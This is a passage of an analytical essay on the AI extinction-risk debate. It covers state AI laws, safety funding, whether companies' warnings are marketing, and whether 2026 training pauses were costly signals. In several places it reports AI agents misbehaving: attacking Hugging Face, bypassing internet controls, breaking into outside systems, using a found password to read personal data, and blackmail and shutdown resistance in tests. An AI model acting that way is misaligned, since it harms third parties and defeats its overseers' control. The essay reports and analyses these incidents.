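Lawmakers passed many laws on present harms while they debated extinction. In May 2025, the US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. California passed rules for companion chatbots that year, including safeguards for users who talk about suicide. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by US states in 2025, while only California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

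The number of laws doesn't measure how strong they are. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and then postponed it. Newsom's 2025 veto of the bill on children's chatbots followed an industry campaign against it, so the veto can be explained without talk of extinction. Concern about present harms also helped to defeat the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the move to remove the freeze, wanted states to be able to protect children and artists.

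Voters in the 2026 midterms cared more about data centres than about superintelligence. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with voters approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 measures that would have helped developers (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

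Yet AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%, according to the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who spoke at a discussion that Mills covered. The difference probably comes from the questions. Someone who voted mainly because of high prices may still say data centres mattered when asked about them, especially if they blame data centres for their electricity bill.

Some people oppose data centres for reasons other than opposition to AI. In an August survey covered in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of Americans mentioned harm to the environment when explaining their views, 15% mentioned quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

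Jobs were a more direct concern. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would end careers they had just begun. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the same discussion that AI executives' warnings about job losses and other dangers had reinforced public anxiety. If he's right, their warnings drew attention to at least one present harm. But critics of the Bletchley summit were mainly concerned about harms other than job losses and data centres, and voters' anger over electricity bills does little to help someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm.

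### Where the money goes

Müller and Spielkamp complain that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 overview that adds up several years of grants. Foundations concerned with present harms have also made large commitments. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025 an overlapping group promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, an initiative whose subjects include democracy, education and work.

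These sums don't show which cause gets more. One is a total of past grants and the others are promises, some of which may include money the foundations would have spent anyway. They also leave out most of the work. Companies pay for much of the research on dangerous abilities and for the staff who remove fraud and abuse from their products. Universities study discrimination with ordinary research grants, and regulators enforce the law from their general budgets. Research on making models more reliable could count towards either cause.

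Even if work on catastrophic risk receives more money than work on present harms, its donors may not have funded the latter otherwise. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety because it feared a catastrophe. Without that fear, it might have given more to global health, another of its main causes, and nothing to research on biased algorithms.

Müller and Spielkamp's deeper objection is to how longtermist donors choose what to fund. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million and that a safe future would contain a quadrillion people (10^15). On average, the project would save a billion lives, more than any charity could hope to save today. Müller and Spielkamp think that work on present risks and work on future risks could inform each other in theory, but that future risks always come out ahead in this arithmetic. They also object that the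 probabilities are experts' personal guesses about something that has never happened.

But people can put extinction first without counting future generations. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive today means 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that estimate has a strong reason to act, even if they care only about the living. A donor who thinks the chance is one in a billion would expect about eight deaths, and should probably fund something else. So settling the dispute about money requires estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

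### Whose risks come first?

Critics of the extinction debate also ask who gets to decide which risks matter. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by three prominent participants in the debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, puts human survival first, while the investor Marc Andreessen prioritises growth. The DAIR Institute starts with marginalised communities and thinks they should be able to refuse a harmful system even when it is technically feasible. Because the comparison uses only one text for each camp, it doesn't show how common these views are.

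Critics in poorer countries add that these countries bear many of AI's harms and have little say over the technology. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer. The Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane has argued since 2020 that importing Western AI makes African countries dependent on foreign companies and holds back local products. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance.

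Those countries are exposed to catastrophic risks too. If AI helped someone create a pandemic, the countries that waited longest for Covid vaccines would probably suffer badly again. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and India signed the Bletchley declaration, which covered catastrophic harm as well as bias and privacy, but they might have chosen different priorities if they had organised the summit.

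Many of the same controls would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Persily recommends testing models before release and reporting incidents. Persily also thinks liability law can deal with some specific harms, but not with an existential threat. The groups that protested about Bletchley argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Swoboda and colleagues agree that rules on current harms might also make extinction less likely.

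But lawmakers still have to decide what these controls cover. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help make a nerve agent won't discover that it marks down women's job applications. A public register of AI incidents could record both cyberattacks and children harmed by chatbots at little extra cost, but only if the law requires companies to report both.

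## Do financial interests distort claims about AI's power and danger?

AI companies tend to advertise the measures that make their products look most capable. Their financial interests are less useful for predicting what they say about danger, because alarm helps some companies and reassurance helps others. Where we can check claims about danger against later evidence, both warnings and reassurances have a mixed record. Some warnings that critics called marketing turned out to be largely right, and some confident reassurances turned out to be wrong.

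### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its abilities. If a model can break into a bank's computers, a customer may assume it can also do the bank's paperwork. Anthropic probably gains the most, since it presents itself as the careful developer. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes AI's enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. OpenAI also benefits when investors hear that its models are close to AGI.

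Nvidia benefits from talk of AI's power because it sells AI chips, but fear of that power can lead to export controls, which reduce its sales. Meta had a similar reason to play down danger while it was giving its best models away. Venture investors have interests on both sides. Menlo Ventures owns a large stake in Anthropic, while other funds own start-ups that would have to comply with new rules.

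Raising alarm about AI can hurt the company that does it. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Critics can also find a selfish motive for almost any statement. Some think AI companies frighten people to raise money. Others think the companies do it to spend less, and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory that they want to slow down because they can't afford their own spending.

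The timing of claims about AI's danger can help show whether financial interests distort them. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product to sell, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. If he talked about extinction mainly to sell AI, we would expect him to have stressed it more once he had a product. But he might have used the fear to launch the company and dropped it once it threatened to bring regulation.

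Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers outside AI companies are just as worried about AI as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but most respondents had no AI company to promote.

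Accused of exaggerating AI's danger to help his business, Amodei replied that "some of the things just can be verified now" and that others depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Enough time has passed to check two warnings.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Publicity would have been useful to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit company the following month.

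OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University reproduced the full model with about $50,000 of computing, which left little reason to keep withholding it. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. No wave of misuse followed, so the delay probably prevented very little harm.

Still, OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was doing the right thing. GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had thought, but people later used better models for phishing, impersonation and political propaganda, as OpenAI had predicted.

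### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

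LeCun, who by then had left Meta to start his own AI company, called the drama "BS from self-delusion". Altman called it "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor, which restricted some of its own models for similar reasons later that year.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its results within a week. The test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The institute soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale to the public, could also complete the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts.

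Software developers had very different experiences with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it had found in Firefox. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a report that described five vulnerabilities as confirmed. His team accepted only one, of low severity, and he concluded that the hype was mainly marketing. Each result may be typical of a different kind of software, since curl is much smaller than a browser and people had already searched it thoroughly for flaws.

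AISLE, a security company that sells a competing service, found that small, cheap models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised if researchers showed them the relevant code. Finding that code in a whole operating system is much harder, but the result still suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage was smaller than it looked. Anthropic was right that AI had become dangerously good at hacking, but if it meant to suggest that only its own model could do this, that claim had weaker support.

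### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of simple games whose rules players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with another.

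A harness shows the model the game, passes its moves back to the game and helps determine what it remembers. The foundation's Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so the foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. The Next Web summed up the difference in a headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

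OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. That is a fair description of Astra with OpenAI's own software, but comparing its 99.9% with a rival's Standard score would exaggerate OpenAI's lead. Even the lower score was far above the roughly 0.5% that the best model had scored in March. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### How much research Claude does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings, which is a good reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

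The 26% figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole project would still take 74% of the original time, so progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about AI that improves itself while describing it to prospective investors as a "competitive advantage", according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI that improves itself could be both profitable and dangerous.

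Outsiders have also found that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on this in November 2026, and many forecasters responded by predicting much earlier dates for superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks the risk of losing control in 2027 is real but that some forecasters overreacted.

### When declaring AGI was worth money

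Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach it when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on market conditions as well as on what a system can do. A system that could do any intellectual work might not meet the definition if competition kept prices low, and a much less capable one might meet it if its maker had a monopoly.

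When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. In April 2026 they changed the deal again, so OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. OpenAI now has much less to gain from Microsoft by declaring AGI, though such a claim could still help it sell shares.

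### Forecasts of job loss

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the warning that November in CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, describing this as a future "we could see" if nobody acted. His forecast hasn't failed, since it runs until May 2030, but its earliest date has passed without anything on that scale. US unemployment was still below 5% in spring 2026.

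The best evidence for Amodei's concern comes from young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Amodei may have been right about who would be affected first, but the effect so far is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs that he warned of.

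One reason may be that extra output is not always useful. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had produced "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside technology. Zero is probably too low, since 37% of companies told McKinsey in 2026 that AI had affected their earnings. But that share hadn't grown in a year, even though more large companies were using AI agents widely.

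### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic writes in its S-1 that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The concerns apply especially to systems that people misuse or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy. In that sentence, Anthropic doesn't give a probability or say that it shares the concerns.

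Amodei is often blunter in public than Anthropic is in its IPO filing. He has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his range as 10–25%. Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade. On jobs, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as telling investors to expect disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". That is much milder than Amodei's own view, as he thinks half of entry-level office jobs could disappear.

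But Amodei doesn't always sound more worried in public. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns against "doomerism", by which he partly means thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. In September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that the closest Amodei came to answering was to say the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Most people wouldn't describe a 10–25% chance of catastrophe that way, so Soares's complaint that Amodei softens the danger has some merit.

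Anthropic has also made admissions to investors that are more specific than most public warnings. It says its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. In a September draft, it said the financial returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*.

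### Why companies list every risk

US law requires a company selling shares to describe the important risks. If it leaves one out and the shares later lose value because of that risk, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives companies a financial reason to disclose even unlikely risks. To use invented numbers, if a risk has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a $10 billion lawsuit, avoiding that lawsuit is worth about $10 million, while paying a lawyer to write a paragraph disclosing the risk might cost a few thousand dollars. The threat of a lawsuit matters for catastrophes that investors would survive, but not for human extinction.

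Long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic's list is unusually long, filling 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250.

The extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic's earlier talk of extinction was branding that carried little risk, whereas the company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. Liability does discourage false statements, but a claim that something "could" happen is very hard to prove false, and lawyers might include it even if management considered the risk tiny.

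Investors can also sue a company for describing something that has already happened as merely possible, and a federal appeals court has let such suits proceed against Alphabet and Facebook. News reports disagree about whether Anthropic's filing does this. Direct Message News reads it as saying that Anthropic's models have already resisted shutdown and shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says the passage concerns future systems. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. If IBTimes UK is right, the filing gave investors a milder account than Anthropic's research gave its readers.

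Critics also disagree about whether the filing as a whole exaggerates the danger. Those who see safety talk as marketing can point to the founders' letter, which presents Anthropic as created largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the filing goes a bit further than most but is still fairly typical.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti complains instead that the filing counts harm to the public only when it might cost shareholders money. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

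Mowshowitz's reading fits the wording best. The law can explain much of the length, and a company trying to sell shares by frightening people would be unlikely to write "concerns have been raised".

### Checking the reassurances

Executives and investors who reassured the public also made claims that we can now check. These are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to judge whether optimists or pessimists are right more often.

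| Date | Who | Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, AI investor | AI won't come alive "any more than your toaster will" | OpenAI's agents broke their instructions and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| November 2023 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time | AI would be able to reason in two to three years | OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, ten months later |
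| April 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Nothing that developers would work on in the next year came close to an existential risk | No such threat appeared that year |
| May 2025 | Huang | There was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips | In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case about at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips |
| August 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Predictions of runaway self-improvement and mass job loss were wrong | Unemployment stayed low and developers stayed close together, but AI took on much more AI research |

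Huang's claim about chips, made while arguing against export controls that cost Nvidia sales, is the clearest case of a reassurance that served the speaker's business and turned out to be wrong. Zuckerberg's claim turned out to be right, partly because he limited it to one year. By September 2026 he was citing safety and security concerns as the reason for delaying one of Meta's models.

Andreessen's claim that AI has no wants of its own is harder to judge. An article in Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, though it still considers the case a reason for concern. If that is right, Andreessen could be correct. But software can break into a company's computers without wanting anything, so his point is less reassuring than he suggested.

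Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the frontier developers' fears as a "distraction" in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. He added that if the developers couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia would lose some of its biggest customers if the labs closed, so the remark is hard to read as a sales pitch.

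Anthropic has also offered reassurance about incidents caused by its own models. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence that the models had misaligned goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists the letter among complaints by Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, and notes that Anthropic later walked it back.

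## Do companies act as if they believe their warnings?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time, and probably money, for safety in 2026, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything their leaders have said. But most of the delays were short, several followed accidents that would have alarmed any company, and both companies kept releasing powerful models. They reply that if a company slows down alone, a less careful competitor will take the lead, which is partly true. A few employees have risked large sums to warn the public, and their warnings are more convincing than their employers'.

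### Why a costly act is better evidence than a warning

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger from AI is grave. A company would warn the public 90% of the time if it were grave and 60% of the time if it weren't, since warnings also bring publicity. Out of 1,000 cases, the 200 grave ones produce 180 warnings and the other 800 produce 480. A warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27% (180 out of 660).

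Now suppose the company delays its best product, which it would do 50% of the time if the danger were grave and 10% of the time if it weren't. It would delay in 100 of the 200 grave cases and 80 of the 800 others, so a delay should raise the estimate to about 56%. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because it is expensive for someone who doesn't believe the message. If the company doesn't delay, the estimate should fall to about 12%.

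An expensive act can still be weak evidence. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has to stop and fix the problem, whatever it thinks about extinction. If it would pause 90% of the time when the danger was grave and 80% of the time when it wasn't, a pause should raise a 20% estimate of grave danger only to 22%.

A company's sacrifices are also primarily evidence of its beliefs, which may be wrong. Anthropic's leaders see unreleased models, but they feared AGI before any of those models existed. Someone who distrusts the leaders' judgement should change their own view of the risk much less than these numbers suggest, however sincere those leaders are.

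### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

| Act | Trigger | Length | Main cost | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (summer) | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Later models | Fewer accidents and lawsuits |
| OpenAI pauses more training (September) | An agent got around internet controls | No end date announced | Later models | The same |
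| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor safety results | No new date announced | Sales from October | Avoids selling an unreliable agent |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (summer) | Claude models broke into outside systems | Several weeks | Training time | Fewer accidents and lawsuits |
| Anthropic delays its next model (autumn) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Perhaps billions of dollars in revenue | Protects trade secrets |
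| Anthropic's wait before new models help build others | Concern about self-improving AI | 14 days per model | Probably small | Supports its case for a law that binds rivals |

OpenAI's first pause, which Kahn (2026) reports in his newsletter, affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The next month, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's internet controls and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It kept selling its existing models, so it mainly lost time on future ones.

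Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but held it back after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The timing was bad for OpenAI, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days earlier. But Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Few businesses want an agent like that, so a company with no fear of extinction might well have made the same decision.

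Altman also said that, with everything happening in safety, it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds. OpenAI had already let it be known that it probably wouldn't be ready to sell shares until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed accidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic later told investors about failed tests in which four models got into real computer systems, in sessions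 lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take over an outside system and read someone's personal data. Any company would want to fix such failures before its customers found out.

Anthropic moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January. This six-week delay is more informative because no accident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, and has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

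The delay could be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% on the second. If all of that growth came from new models and the delay pushed it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower, or roughly $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The real cost is probably smaller, because some growth comes from customers using older models more, but it could be larger if customers switched to a rival's model.

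The delay also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic told investors that it wanted stronger safeguards against theft of its intellectual property and model weights, the trained parameters needed to copy Claude. A company worried only about competitors would want those safeguards too.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. He still believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that the shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay about the delay made headlines. The rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and Anthropic had disclosed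 the delay five weeks earlier.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weaker signal because it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for the whole industry. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that he may lengthen Anthropic's wait over time. Anthropic also decides for itself which projects count as safety research and are exempt from the wait.

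Two less publicised delays may be better evidence, because a delay that the public learns about months later makes poor advertising. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and, by his own estimate, had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some large companies had been using the model since April, but the delay was still much longer than six weeks. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. He was about to close a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less capable than they had feared. That delay was short, but Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) repeats Bloomberg's report that Amodei called the decision "painful".

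Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has also been costly, but it is about how the military may use AI rather than how fast to build it.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment, in place since 2023, to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its new safety policy includes goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases. It also turns some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion the same month. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

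According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it were in the lead and also faced a material risk of catastrophe. This is a serious weakness, because a company may be most tempted to cut corners when it is slightly behind.

Anthropic had changed its promises before. In 2023 it said that by the time a model reached its third safety level, it would have defined the fourth, including detailed warning signs to test for. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, makes the more serious accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early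 investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then did so without admitting to a change of policy.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This limits the damage from any single change, but if every company aimed only to stay slightly ahead of the competitor with the weakest safeguards, that competitor would set the standard for all of them.

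An offer to slow down if others do is also weak evidence that a company believes its warnings, at least until its rivals accept. A company with no fear of AGI could make the offer almost as readily as one terrified of it. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse.

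### Releases during the calls to slow down

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, four days after publishing its slowdown paper, according to The Next Web. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the September essay, but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that none of the companies had named a future model it would delay because of the essay. Anthropic's delay in the autumn partly answers that complaint.

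Anthropic defended Opus 5.5 in its launch announcement, saying that its call for a slower pace was largely about models that can fully automate AI research, which it expects soon (quoted in Dagens PS, *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*). This is consistent with what Amodei had asked for. But Anthropic uses its current models to build the next ones, and releasing Opus 5.5 on schedule also brought in money for the models it is worried about.

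Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event, though the author admits he can't prove that anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker than it looks, because more than half the days from September to November fell within ten days of an Anthropic model launch, so warnings issued on random dates would often have come close to one.

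The September warning was also a strange way to sell shares. AI stocks fell sharply after it, and commentators wondered whether Anthropic's banks would lower the price or postpone the sale. Losing even one per cent of Anthropic's eventual $1.5 trillion valuation would have meant losing $15 billion, so Amodei was risking other people's money and his own. The sale went very well, but that doesn't mean he knew it would.

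Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that its precautions may let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reports. It also warns that pauses in training could delay revenue. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but won't limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. The delay Anthropic disclosed in the same filing is a small exception to the second conclusion.

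Reuters reported that Anthropic, in an earlier draft of the filing, called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the market would reward safe and trustworthy AI. If Anthropic were sure of that, it would have less reason to fear slowing down alone.

### The argument against slowing down alone

The companies' reply describes a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two companies are racing. The table uses invented scores to show how good each outcome is for one of them.

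| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 2 |
| Company keeps racing | 10 | 4 |

The company scores 2 points more by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 points each, when they could have had 8 each if neither had raced. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or dishonest.

A company that thinks it might lose control of its own AI should value winning the race less, so its score for winning might fall from 10 to 6. It would then prefer to slow down, but only if it could be sure its rival was slowing down too, so it would want inspections more than anything else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

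Amodei also has reasons for opposing a complete pause. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he wants its benefits in medicine and science, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On the day the shares started trading, he promised that the company wouldn't "bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. Outsiders can't test that promise until keeping it would badly hurt the company.

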